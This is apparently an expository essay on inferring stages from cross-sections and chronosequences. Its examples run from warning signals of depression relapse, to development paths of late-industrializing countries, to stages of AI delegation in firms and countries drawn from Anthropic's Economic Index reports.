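Without replicates, researchers have to look for a rise in each person's own record. Wichers had worked on the 2014 study, yet in *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression* (2016), she, Groot and colleagues wrote that direct evidence of this kind was "still missing". They monitored one person for 239 days and found that the autocorrelation of negative moods rose before a relapse into depression. Researchers can't estimate from one case how often such a signal appears without a relapse or fails to appear before one.

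Larger studies measure this with two percentages. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with an abrupt change who had a signal beforehand. *Specificity* is the share of people without an abrupt change who had no signal. In *Detecting Impending Symptom Transitions Using Early-Warning Signals*, 41 people starting treatment for depression rated their moods five times a day for four months. Nine of them had an abrupt change in symptoms. If rising autocorrelation in at least one mood measure counts as a signal, the reported percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

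| | Abrupt change | No abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 8 | 20 |
| No signal | 1 | 12 |

A signal was present in 8 of the 9 people who had an abrupt change, a sensitivity of 89 percent. But it was also present in 20 of the 32 who had no abrupt change, so specificity was only 37.5 percent. Of the 28 people with a signal, 29 percent had an abrupt change, compared with 22 percent of the whole sample, so knowing that someone has a signal does little to help predict an abrupt change. Counting signals in a single mood measure, rather than in any of several, raised specificity to about 73 percent but cut sensitivity to about 44 percent.

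Helmich and colleagues collected results from nine studies of this kind. The five in the table below had more than a few participants and reported both percentages for autocorrelation. Where a study used several methods, the figures come from the one that calculates autocorrelation in a moving window. The ranges come from different settings of the same method.

| Participants | Ratings | People with / without an abrupt change | Sensitivity | Specificity |
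|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk young adults | Once a day for 183 days | 26 / 71 | 24–30% | 70–76% |
| Adults with bipolar disorder | 5 a day for 122 days | 7 to depression and 8 to mania / 9 | 25–36% | 75–84% |
| Adults in remission from depression | 10 a day on 24 days over 8 weeks | 22 / 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Adults in remission from depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 19 / 18 | 37–42% | 78–94% |
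| Adults in treatment for depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 9 / 32 | 44% | 73% |

Adding a signal's sensitivity and specificity gives a rough measure of how informative it is. A useless signal appears equally often in people with and without an abrupt change, so its total is 100, as in Helmich and colleagues' example of 40 percent sensitivity with 60 percent specificity. A perfect signal would score 200. The total was about 100 for the young adults and for the people who gave ten ratings a day. The second group in remission had the highest total, between 115 and 136. Helmich and colleagues warn against comparing the studies closely, because the studies differed in their methods and in how they defined an abrupt change.

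That best result appears to come from the study also reported in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* (Smit, Helmich and colleagues, 2025). The study followed 37 formerly depressed people as they stopped taking antidepressants, when the risk of relapse was high, and collected an average of 524 ratings from each. Across different versions of the analysis, signals preceded recurrence in 32.9 percent of cases. People whose depression returned had more than three times as many significant signals as those who stayed well. Smit and colleagues call this the first systematic evidence that the signals are more common before a recurrence.

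How useful such a signal is also depends on how common relapse is. Suppose sensitivity is 40 percent and specificity is 86 percent. If half the people relapse, as in this study, about three signals in four will be correct. If only one person in ten relapses, fewer than one in four will be. In both cases, 60 percent of relapses will occur without a signal. The signals are better than chance in this group, but too unreliable for deciding who needs treatment.

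Trends in variance differed significantly between people who relapsed and those who did not, but trends in autocorrelation showed no significant difference, although earlier comparisons between people had focused on autocorrelation. In another study that Helmich and colleagues reviewed, 29 adults with bipolar disorder rated themselves daily for a year. Autocorrelation in their ratings rose late in the run-up to mania, but with depression it rose during episodes rather than before them. This fits Schreuder and colleagues' finding that autocorrelation reflects how depressed people already are.

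These results also weaken the suggestion that earlier studies of depression failed only because they looked a year ahead. The later studies covered the weeks before an abrupt change and still missed more than half of the cases when using one mood measure at a time. Researchers can observe the rise that the theory predicts only by following individuals, but even doing so has not yet let them predict abrupt changes well.

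### Why long diaries miss so much

The timing of the ratings may account for some of the failures. If a fraction $\alpha$ of a mood remains after one hour, $\alpha^k$ remains after $k$ hours. An hourly autocorrelation of 0.8 therefore becomes 0.51 at three-hour intervals and 0.005 at daily ones. If the hourly figure rises to 0.9, the three-hour figure rises to 0.73 and the daily one to 0.08. Five ratings a day could reveal such a change, but a daily diary almost certainly could not, which may explain the poor results for the young adults. More frequent ratings are not enough on their own. The people who gave ten a day did so on only three days a week, and Helmich and colleagues say the gaps impaired the analysis.

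Researchers may also miss a warning by measuring the wrong mood. Slowing down need not appear in the variable that eventually changes most, so before one person's depression, irritability might linger while sadness fades as quickly as before. If participants use a narrower part of the rating scale as the months pass, that can hide a rise in variance. Some depressions may also begin without any slowing down, for example after a bereavement.

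All these explanations are plausible, but together they make the theory hard to refute. If a signal is missing, defenders of the theory can say that the researchers chose the wrong mood, interval or kind of transition. Helmich and colleagues consider the hypothesis extremely difficult to falsify until researchers can specify in advance when slowing down should occur. Ecologists have not solved the problem either; in a meta-analysis of 126 ecosystems, signals appeared before only 13 percent of transitions.

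To see how autocorrelation changes over time, analysts calculate it within a window of one person's record, such as 30 days, then move the window forward and repeat the calculation. Boettiger and Hastings point out that this replaces an average over replicates with an average over time, which assumes that the process is ergodic, but the change the analyst is looking for would make it nonergodic. The method can still work if the process is nearly stationary within each window.

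A small calculation shows how the assumption can create a false signal. Suppose a person's fluctuations keep a variance of 1.33 and an autocorrelation of 0.5 throughout, but the person's average mood drifts steadily by 4 points during one window. The drift adds $4^2/12=1.33$ to the variance in the window, and almost all of that carries over from each reading to the next. The measured variance therefore doubles to 2.67, and the measured autocorrelation rises to about

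$$\frac{0.5\cdot1.33+1.33}{2.67}=0.75.$$

Both statistics have risen even though the person recovers from disturbances as fast as ever. The analyst can subtract the drift first, but must decide which slow movements are drift and which are the slow recoveries that the method is meant to detect.

Overlapping windows also make it hard to judge whether a rise is significant. Two 30-day windows that start a day apart share 29 days, so their autocorrelations will be nearly equal. Analysts often measure the trend with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of windows and is 1 if the later window always has the higher value. But the standard significance test for $\tau$ treats these values as independent. Boettiger and Hastings warn that with enough data this test will find a significant trend whether or not there is a real warning signal.

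### Systems chosen because they collapsed

Researchers often test warning signals on records of lakes, climates or patients already known to have changed suddenly. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that this choice can make a worthless signal look successful. The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In a California case, an expert calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit, and the jury convicted a defendant who matched it. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match.

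To test how this applies to warning signals, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that shrinks to extinction if it falls below a certain size. They kept the birth and death rules constant, so the population's ability to recover from small disturbances never weakened, as it would on the approach to a tipping point. Even so, 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. The researchers calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window before each collapse and found upward trends more often than in identical populations that had survived.

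A healthy population usually recovers from a few bad years. It collapses only if it suffers so many losses in quick succession that it crosses the threshold before it can recover. During that run, each reading is lower than the last but close to it, which raises the measured autocorrelation, and all of the readings are far from the average, which raises the variance. Both statistics therefore rise by chance, even though the population's rate of recovery has not slowed. Most populations at the start of such a run would recover, so a forecaster who raised an alarm at that point would usually be wrong.

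A depression that follows several bad weeks could produce the same pattern. Comparing people who relapse with people who stay well does not remove this bias, because a run of bad days severe enough to end in relapse appears, by definition, only in those who relapsed. The bias could therefore account for some of the extra signals that Smit and colleagues found, although their study can't show how many. Fitting a model of an approaching tipping point to the whole record may help. Boettiger and Hastings found no false trend in any of the 266 collapses when they used their version of this method, but they do not consider it immune to the bias. Experiments with replicates avoid the bias because researchers can include every replicate, not only those that collapsed.

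Helmich and colleagues report that in all the mood studies they reviewed, researchers identified abrupt changes after collecting the data and then looked back for warning signals. A doctor would have to test repeatedly without knowing whether a relapse was coming. If each weekly test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a healthy person would have a 58 percent chance of at least one in 17 independent tests. Tests on overlapping windows of data would be less independent, which would make that chance lower but still well above 5 percent. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more relapses.

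Simply watching for a worsening mood may work better. Helmich and colleagues recommend exploring *statistical process control*, a way of checking whether a person's recent scores have moved outside their own normal range. In a common version, the monitor updates a moving average $z$ with each new score $x$:

$$z_t=\lambda x_t+(1-\lambda)z_{t-1}.$$

Suppose a person's sadness scores had a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 during a healthy period, and $\lambda=0.2$. If the scores are independent, an alarm limit for $z$ set three standard errors above the mean is $20+3\cdot10\sqrt{0.2/1.8}=30$. One very bad score of 50 raises $z$ from 20 to 26, which is below the limit. A second 50 in a row raises it to 30.8 and triggers an alarm.

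When researchers applied such limits to existing mood records, scores repeatedly exceeded them before 45 to 82 percent of transitions to depression, depending on the analysis. The same happened in 11 to 42 percent of people who stayed well. These figures look better than those for autocorrelation, although both come from retrospective analyses. The method also needs weeks or months of data from when the person was healthy, and most patients have no reason to start recording their moods until that period has ended.

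## Whether late-developing countries and late-adopting firms repeat the path of early ones

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economist Walt Rostow placed all nations on a single path. Each starts as a traditional society, acquires the preconditions for growth, "takes off" within a few decades, matures, and reaches an age of mass consumption. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802, Japan's to 1878–1900 and India's to the years after 1952. Rostow drew on national histories as well as comparisons between countries, but using Japan's past to forecast India's future treats countries as a chronosequence, with take-off as the starting event. That forecast works if all countries follow the same curve.

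The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that countries do not all follow the same curve as they industrialize. Britain industrialized first. German firms could copy British machinery but needed a lot of capital at once, which they got from large banks. Russia had no such banks, so the state raised the money through taxes. Gerschenkron expected countries that started further behind to grow in a faster spurt, with bigger plants and more heavy industry.

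This is still a regular pattern, but the path now depends on a country's gap $g_i$ behind the leaders when it starts, as well as on the time since its start date $s_i$:

$$y_i(t)=f(t-s_i,\;g_i).$$

Britain industrialized first and had no leader to catch up with, so a country that starts far behind would learn more from an earlier latecomer such as Germany.

### Income and democracy

Rich countries are much more democratic than poor ones. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959 that economic development creates democracy, a claim known as *modernization theory*. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) point out in *Income and Democracy* that this claim implies a country should become more democratic as it grows richer, not only that rich countries should be democratic.

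They measured democracy mainly with an index of political rights from the organization Freedom House, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across 147 countries in the 1990s, a country twice as rich as another scored about 0.13 higher. To see what happens within countries, they used observations at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000 and the model

$$d_{it}=\alpha d_{i,t-1}+\gamma y_{i,t-1}+\mu_t+\delta_i+u_{it}.$$

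Here $d_{it}$ is country $i$'s democracy score, $y$ is the logarithm of its income per person, $\mu_t$ is a period effect shared by all countries and $u_{it}$ is the remaining error. The *country fixed effect* $\delta_i$ is a separate constant for each country. Like subtracting a unit's average, it removes differences between countries that don't change over time, such as geography. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but once each has its own constant, that difference no longer affects $\gamma$. Instead, $\gamma$ depends on whether Colombia becomes more democratic, relative to the world trend, when its income grows faster than the world trend.

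Without fixed effects, $\gamma$ was 0.072, with a standard error of 0.010. With them it was 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035. These figures do not quite rule each other out, because two standard errors above 0.010 is 0.080. The contrast is sharper in versions that leave out the previous democracy score:

| Comparison | Slope on log income | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Across countries, 1990s | 0.181 | 0.019 |
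| Five-yearly data, no fixed effects | 0.233 | 0.013 |
| Same data, with fixed effects | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Changes within countries, 1970–1995 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Changes within countries, 1900–2000 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

The last row uses a different index of democracy, Polity, and covers only 37 countries.

As Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, fixed effects discard the large differences between countries and keep the smaller changes within them, so errors in the income figures matter more and pull the slope toward zero. But random errors alone could shrink the slope from 0.233 to 0.044 only if they made up about four fifths of the remaining variation in income.

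A more serious objection is that $\gamma$ is the same for every country in this model. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) let the effect of income vary and found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries, and also among the former colonies. Such differences can cancel out in an average, as with the schoolchildren who reacted in opposite ways to feeling in control. But this objection doesn't justify using the cross-section, because if the effect varies, no single slope describes how countries change.

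Another comment, *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, goes further, arguing that the original method was bound to produce insignificant effects of income and that a small change in the estimation reveals a strong effect.

If income does not make countries democratic, something else has to explain why richer countries are more democratic. The estimated effect of democracy on income is too small to explain it. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues estimate in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent in the long run, but the data from the 1990s imply that a country with the highest democracy score is typically about seven times as rich as one with the lowest.

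Another possibility is that income promotes democracy slowly, over centuries. Countries that grew faster over the past 500 years became more democratic, and the gradients in the previous forest studies showed how a slow effect may not show up in short records. The lack of a relationship between income and democracy over the whole twentieth century makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

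Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that countries took different paths at a few turning points, such as European colonization, and that some of these paths led to both wealth and democracy. Among former colonies, the 500-year relationship disappears once they account for the density of the native population in 1500, the date of independence and early limits on rulers' power. They concede that other explanations could fit these results. If they are right, rich and poor countries resemble the spruce forests of Glacier Bay, where the oldest sites had different surroundings from the start.

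A forecaster in 1970 who expected growing countries to become more democratic might still have been right about many of them, even those where growth did not contribute to the change. Incomes and democracy both tended to rise around the world, and the model assigns that shared rise to the period effects $\mu_t$.

### Industry that peaks early

Changes in employment fit Rostow's idea better. According to the World Economic Forum's *Are emerging economies deindustrializing too quickly?* (2017), growth has moved workers from agriculture into services in every country with data. Industry's share of employment usually rises and then falls. Most late-developing countries have repeated this sequence, though Colombia is an exception.

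They have not repeated its size or timing. Rodrik (2016), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, fitted a hump-shaped curve to manufacturing's share of employment in 42 countries, with a fixed effect for each. If the share depends on log income as $b\ln y-c(\ln y)^2$, it peaks where

$$\ln y^*=\frac{b}{2c}.$$

Rodrik let $b$ and $c$ take different values before and after 1990, a dividing line he calls somewhat arbitrary. He did the same for manufacturing's share of output. The table gives incomes per person in 1990 international dollars, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

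| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share of employment | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income at that peak | $11,048 (8,785–14,017) | $4,273 (3,831–4,735) |
| Peak share of output | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income at that peak | $47,099 (19,667–112,081) | $20,537 (12,429–34,061) |

A planner using the earlier curve would have expected a country with an income of $6,000 to see the share of its jobs in factories keep rising for years. On the later curve, that country was already past its peak. The evidence for output is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

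Individual countries show an even wider spread. Manufacturing employment peaked in the United States in 1953, in Britain and Sweden in 1961, in Italy in 1980 and in India in 2002. Rodrik estimates that income at the peak was around $14,000 in Britain, Sweden and Italy, but only about $700 in India and many countries of sub-Saharan Africa.

These country dates probably exaggerate the difference. Rodrik identified each peak by eye, as the year when the share began to fall, so only countries whose share has already started falling have a peak date. This excludes poor countries that will industrialize for another thirty years but includes those whose industry has already faltered, so countries that stopped early are overrepresented among the late developers. Fitting a curve to all the years of data is less vulnerable to this bias because it also uses countries whose share is still rising.

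The dates also suggest a reason for the lower peaks. Ghana peaked in 1978, Italy and Mexico in 1980 and Zambia in 1985, although their incomes were very different. If something reduced factory employment worldwide at about the same time, each country would have peaked at whatever income it had then reached. Rodrik's explanation is partly of this kind. He argues that developing countries opened up to trade while manufacturing was moving to East Asia, and that those without a strong export industry lost factory jobs.

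Exporters of manufactured goods did better, as this explanation predicts. Rodrik separated countries where manufactured goods made up more than 75 percent of exports from the rest, and compared the years after 2000 with those before 1960, allowing for income and population. In the exporting countries, manufacturing's share of employment was 9 percentage points lower in the later period, and its share of output had hardly changed. In the other countries, both shares were 12 points lower. Asian countries kept their manufacturing jobs better than countries in any other region. A latecomer could still follow something like the old path, but this was possible partly because other latecomers could not.

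Later data help to separate a cohort effect from a period effect. If starting late had locked countries into a smaller industrial sector, their decline should have continued, whereas a decline caused by a temporary shock could reverse. Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021), in *A manufacturing renaissance?*, followed 51 countries from 1990 to 2018 and found that deindustrialization was widespread until the early 2000s and then reversed. That favors a period effect, at least in part. *Premature Deindustrialization* (2022), a different paper from Rodrik's, uses a stricter definition. It counts only episodes in which a country, for a decade or more, lost industry faster than an efficient economy would have, and finds ten, mostly in Latin America.

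Manufacturing's share of jobs can recover without a country returning to the old path. The journal version of Kruse and colleagues' study, *A manufacturing (re)naissance?*, reports that unregistered firms seem to have driven the growth in African manufacturing employment. Bekhti's *Manufacturing in Structural Change* adds that the mix of industries within manufacturing can shift greatly while its total share stays the same. Two countries with 15 percent of their workers in manufacturing could therefore be at the same stage by this measure but differ widely in which industries employ those workers and whether the firms are registered.

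### Arriving late and using less

Studies of single technologies come closer to the common-curve condition, because the starting event is clear. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found in 2010 that the spread of a technology follows much the same curve in each country, shifted sideways by the time the technology took to arrive. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended this method by also measuring how far each country's curve is shifted up or down. After allowing for income and general productivity, their model has the form

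$$\ln u_c(t)=h_c+f(t-\tau-D_c).$$

Here $u_c$ is country $c$'s use of the technology and $\tau$ is the year it was invented. The *adoption lag* $D_c$ is the number of years from then until the country adopted it, and $h_c$ reflects how intensively the country uses it at a given age.

A single survey cannot separate the two shifts. Suppose the number of telephones per 100 people in each country equals the years since telephones arrived times a constant $H$, which can differ between countries. The leading country has $H=1$ and got telephones 50 years ago, so it has 50 per 100 people. Country A also has $H=1$ but got them 10 years ago, while country B has $H=0.25$ and got them 40 years ago. Both have 10 telephones per 100 people, so a survey would put them at the same stage. Ten years later, A has 20 and B has 12.5. A will reach the leader's present level 40 years after the survey, but B will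 take 160 years.

Repeated measurements can distinguish A from B, because A's use is growing by 10 percent a year and B's by 2.5 percent. Comin and Mestieri rely on this difference. In their model, growth in use starts high and then declines, so a country whose growth in use is slowing quickly must have adopted recently. Once the curves have flattened, the remaining gap reflects intensity.

They applied the model to 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The average adoption lag was 42 years. The average country's intensity was 47 percent of the level in 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan. The averages for some technologies were:

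| Technology | Year of invention | Adoption lag (years) | Intensity (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones, so countries came to adopt technologies at more similar times. Part of the fall is automatic, because a technology invented in 1983 is too recent to have a lag of 130 years. The gap in adoption intensity between Western and other countries grew by about 0.5 percent for each year later a technology was invented, but not steadily. It is much wider for cars than for spindles, but narrower for computers and cellphones than for cars. Comin and Mestieri found that a gradual trend fitted better than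 a single break around 1860.

The shape of the curve did carry over from country to country. When Comin and Mestieri let the curvature differ between countries, they could not reject a match with the leading countries in 94 percent of cases. That is close to the 95 percent expected at their 5 percent significance level if every country had exactly the same curvature. But they would also fail to reject a match where records were short or noisy, and only 65 percent of the country-technology pairs gave estimates plausible and precise enough to use in the main results. Many of the others had no data from the early, curved part of the path.

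Latecomers thus seem to have followed a similar path, but often at a lower level, and the gap was large enough to affect living standards. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of this increase. In the twentieth century, the main cause was how intensively countries used technologies rather than how late they adopted them. Their earlier analysis of 15 technologies also found that countries differed more in intensity than in timing. Adding newer information technologies and sustainable energy hardly changes the averages. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, covers 31 technologies and finds an average adoption lag of 41 years and an intensity of use in developing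 economies of 53 percent of the advanced level.

Followers have done better at catching up within a single technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by 4 percent a year, which halves them in about 17 years. For technologies developed since 1925, they shrank three times as fast as for older ones. This convergence is compatible with a widening gap in intensity, because a late starter grows quickly while its curve is steep, even if that curve will level off below the leader's. They also found that much the same countries led or trailed across technologies. A country's record with earlier technologies could therefore help to predict its $h_c$ for a new one before the new curve is long enough to show it.

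### From countries to firms

These country curves don't show whether a late-adopting firm repeats an early adopter's path. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country's intensity depends partly on how many producers use the technology. A country could have half the Western intensity because only half as many firms adopted the technology, each using it as fully as a Western firm does, in which case late adopters repeat the early adopters' path. It could also have half the intensity because every firm adopted the technology but used it half as much, in which case they don't. Distinguishing these cases requires a panel that follows the same firms from before they adopt, including those that later abandon the technology.

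American factories took different paths to electrification. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how many early adopters replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. Later factories gave each machine its own motor without having to go through this stage first, so their builders could use lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners of older factories often waited to convert because their existing buildings and equipment were still usable.

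This is a case history rather than a panel, so it cannot show how common such shortcuts are, but it does show that a chronosequence can put stages in backward order. A visitor who assumed that the factory with the longest experience of electricity was the most advanced would have predicted that new factories would eventually install shafts and belts. The newest factories were a better guide to how the oldest would look once rebuilt.

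## What firms and countries at different stages of AI delegation can show

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorted a million conversations with Claude from August 2025 into automated ones, in which the user has Claude complete a task, and augmented ones, in which the user learns from Claude or works on the task with it. Countries that used Claude more per person had a smaller share of automated conversations, even after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of tasks people in each country brought to it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if countries passed through stages of AI use in a fixed order, delegating more as their use grew.

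The comparison uses an index of each country's Claude use, on which Israel scores 7.0, the United States 3.6 and India 0.27. Each additional point went with about 3 percentage points less automation. Over the preceding months, however, automation had risen among Claude's users as a whole. Directive conversations, in which the user hands over a complete task, are the main kind of automated use:

| Conversations from | Directive | All automated | Augmented |
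|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Up to half of the rise in automation by August may be an artifact of Anthropic's change to the model that classifies conversations. With the previous classifier, the August figure was 45 percent instead of 49. Directive use still rose significantly, and it rose across many occupations, so a change in the mix of tasks does not explain the increase.

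The country comparison was more consistent between editions than the trend. In its January 2026 edition, which covers November 2025, Anthropic again found that countries with heavier use had less automation and gave Claude less freedom to make decisions. Neither relation was significant across US states, which are fewer and more alike. The directive share, however, had fallen by 7 points in three months, and Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated how fast automation was growing.

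The index is also a poor measure of a country's stage. If $u_i$ is a country's total use of Claude and $w_i$ its working-age population, the index is

$$\frac{u_i/\sum_j u_j}{w_i/\sum_j w_j}.$$

The index's average across countries, weighted by population, is always 1. If every country doubled its use, every score would stay the same. The index therefore ranks countries against one another but does not show how far adoption has progressed in any of them or in the world as a whole.

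Appel and colleagues nevertheless write that usage diversifies "as adoption matures", partly because coding makes up over half of use in India but about a third worldwide. Across all countries, though, the index explained less than 1 percent of the variation in computing's share of use, and the relation was far from statistically significant. Computing did fall from 40 to 34 percent of chats between March and November 2025, as the idea of stages would predict. But programmers were also moving their work from the chat window to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which may explain the fall instead.

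That move makes trends in chat data hard to interpret. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 chats moved to Claude Code. If all of them were directive, the directive share of the remaining chats would fall from 39 to 32 percent, the same drop that Anthropic recorded. If none were, it would rise to 43 percent. Either change could happen without anyone delegating less. The real move by November was probably smaller, since losing 100 coding chats would have lowered computing's share of chats from 37 to 30 percent, and it fell only to 34.

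People delegate more in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A country comparison based on chats misses much of this delegation.

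### One firm over a few months

Firms might be better units than countries, because a firm can decide to delegate and then reorganize around that decision. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) suggests that one firm may be a preview of others: "Anthropic's present may be your future."

Anthropic's delegation to AI has changed quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude, supervised by people, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), reports that the hours worked by all of Anthropic's AI agents first exceeded those of its employees in March 2026. Interactive agents alone reached their sixfold lead five months later.

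Yearly comparisons of firms would have missed this. A survey in February 2026 would have shown Anthropic near zero on research led by AI, along with almost every other firm. The next survey, in February 2027, would show it far ahead, with no record of the stages in between. Two readings six months apart can't show whether the share of research led by Claude is rising in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve. If it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will be 51 percent in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve on which the odds (the share led by Claude divided by the rest) keep growing at the same rate, it will be about 92 percent.

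Rapid change also makes it harder to assign each firm an age. If a second firm followed exactly the same curve six months behind Anthropic, the two would have been 25 points apart in August, yet a dataset that records only the year each firm adopted AI might list them as the same age. But rapid change also means that an analyst could resurvey firms and run the two-wave test within six months, whereas an ecologist may wait decades to test a chronosequence.

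Even a perfect monthly record of delegation at Anthropic would not show why it rose, because the company gained experience with agents while its models improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. A firm that starts today could catch up almost at once if better models caused most of the increase in delegation, but it may need as long as Anthropic took if experience did.

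Anthropic also differs from most firms in ways unrelated to its stage. It builds the models, its staff know them unusually well, and it tripled in size in a year. Growth alone changes how delegation affects a workforce. According to 华尔街见闻, junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires between early 2025 and 2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of its technical workforce. If a firm with 100 technical staff, 21 of them junior, triples by hiring 200 more, 9 percent of them junior, it ends up with 39 junior staff out of 300, or 13 percent. If a second firm starts with the same staff but stays the same size and replaces ten people a year under the same hiring rule, almost 20 percent of its staff will still be junior after a year. An analyst who used Anthropic to predict the second firm's future would expect its junior share to fall far faster than it can through hiring alone.

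The wider economy shows no comparable change so far. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who also worked on the study of the company's employment, wrote that AI had not significantly affected the US labor market. Unemployment in June was 4.2 percent. The economy may be at an earlier stage than Anthropic, or Anthropic may be on a path few firms will follow, and the figures fit both explanations.

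Some of the evidence from inside the company is stronger than the comparison with other firms. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Stable differences between keen and reluctant employees can't explain this within-unit result, though better models that arrived in the same months could explain part of it.

### New models, new users and missing users

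Anthropic's March 2026 edition contains something close to a chronosequence of people. It covers one week in February, when some users had signed up for the first Claude model in 2023 and others only the day before. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than everyone else to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work through them with Claude, although Anthropic had suggested a year before that experienced users might automate more.

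Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points, with Claude judging whether each one had succeeded. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow kinds of task, and was about 4 after further controls for model, country and purpose. Anthropic suggests that people learn to use Claude better through practice, but it also acknowledges two of the standard problems with a chronosequence. Early users may have been more technical from the start, and the data exclude anyone who signed up a year ago and has since quit.

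Quitting could account for some of the gap. Suppose that half of new users succeed in 60 percent of their conversations, the other half succeed in 75 percent, and nobody improves. If half of the less successful users leave within six months, but only a tenth of the others do, the average success rate rises from 67.5 percent to 69.6 percent, a gain of about 2 points without any learning. To produce the full 5 points, about four fifths of the less successful users would have to leave. That much dropout is possible for a free chatbot, and less would be enough if users differ more widely than this. Anthropic could settle this by following everyone who signed up in one month, including those who stop.

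New models and features affect all these users at the same time, so they act as period effects. Claude gained web search in March 2025, and the share of tasks that involved searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03 percent in the survey before that date to 0.49 percent in the survey after it. The share that involved internet research rose from 0.003 to 0.27 percent around the launch of a dedicated research mode in April. Comparing new and long-time users on any single date would have shown little of this change, because both groups had the same features.

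The trend in the average user's behavior measures how badly such a comparison can mislead. In the earlier notation, $a$ is the effect of a year's experience, $p$ of a year on the calendar and $c$ of starting a year later. As long as the mix of newcomers and long-time users stays the same, the average user is no more experienced from one year to the next. The effect of experience therefore drops out, and the average changes by

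$$p+c,$$

which is also the error in the cross-sectional slope. The directive share of chats rose by 12 points in about eight months and then fell by 7 in three. If the mix of users had been stable, the error would have been large in one direction and then large in the other within a year. The mix was not stable, because Claude gained many new users, and an influx of newcomers who delegate more could have caused some of the rise. But no correction for a constant bias would have worked in both periods.

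Anthropic took its February sample in the week it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. If experienced users tried the new model first, some of the difference between them and newcomers came from the release and might have disappeared a month later.

Late adopters also start with much stronger systems. The Next Web cites measurements by the evaluation group METR that the length of task AI can reliably complete on its own was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a firm that starts one year after another begins with systems that can handle tasks eight times as long, and a firm that starts two years later begins with systems that can handle tasks 64 times as long. The late starter may never go through a stage like the early starter's first year, when staff had to check every few minutes of work.

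Failed firms are missing from the data, just as users who quit are. A survey of operating firms can't include a company that delegated its bookkeeping to an agent and went bankrupt over the errors, or one that refused to delegate and closed after losing its customers to cheaper rivals. The second kind matters for gradual disempowerment because competition is supposed to drive that process. If firms that keep people in charge go out of business, average delegation will rise even if no surviving firm changes. Dropout, which statisticians usually treat as a bias to remove, may therefore be part of what they want to measure here, so they need records of which firms closed and how much those firms had delegated.

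### Call centers in rich and poor countries

Call centers adopted AI early, and many of them serve customers in other countries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that worldwide headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

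The Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call center work, was still adding jobs in the industry in 2025. Contact centers and related business services grew by about 60,000 workers to 1.68 million, according to industry association figures cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan.

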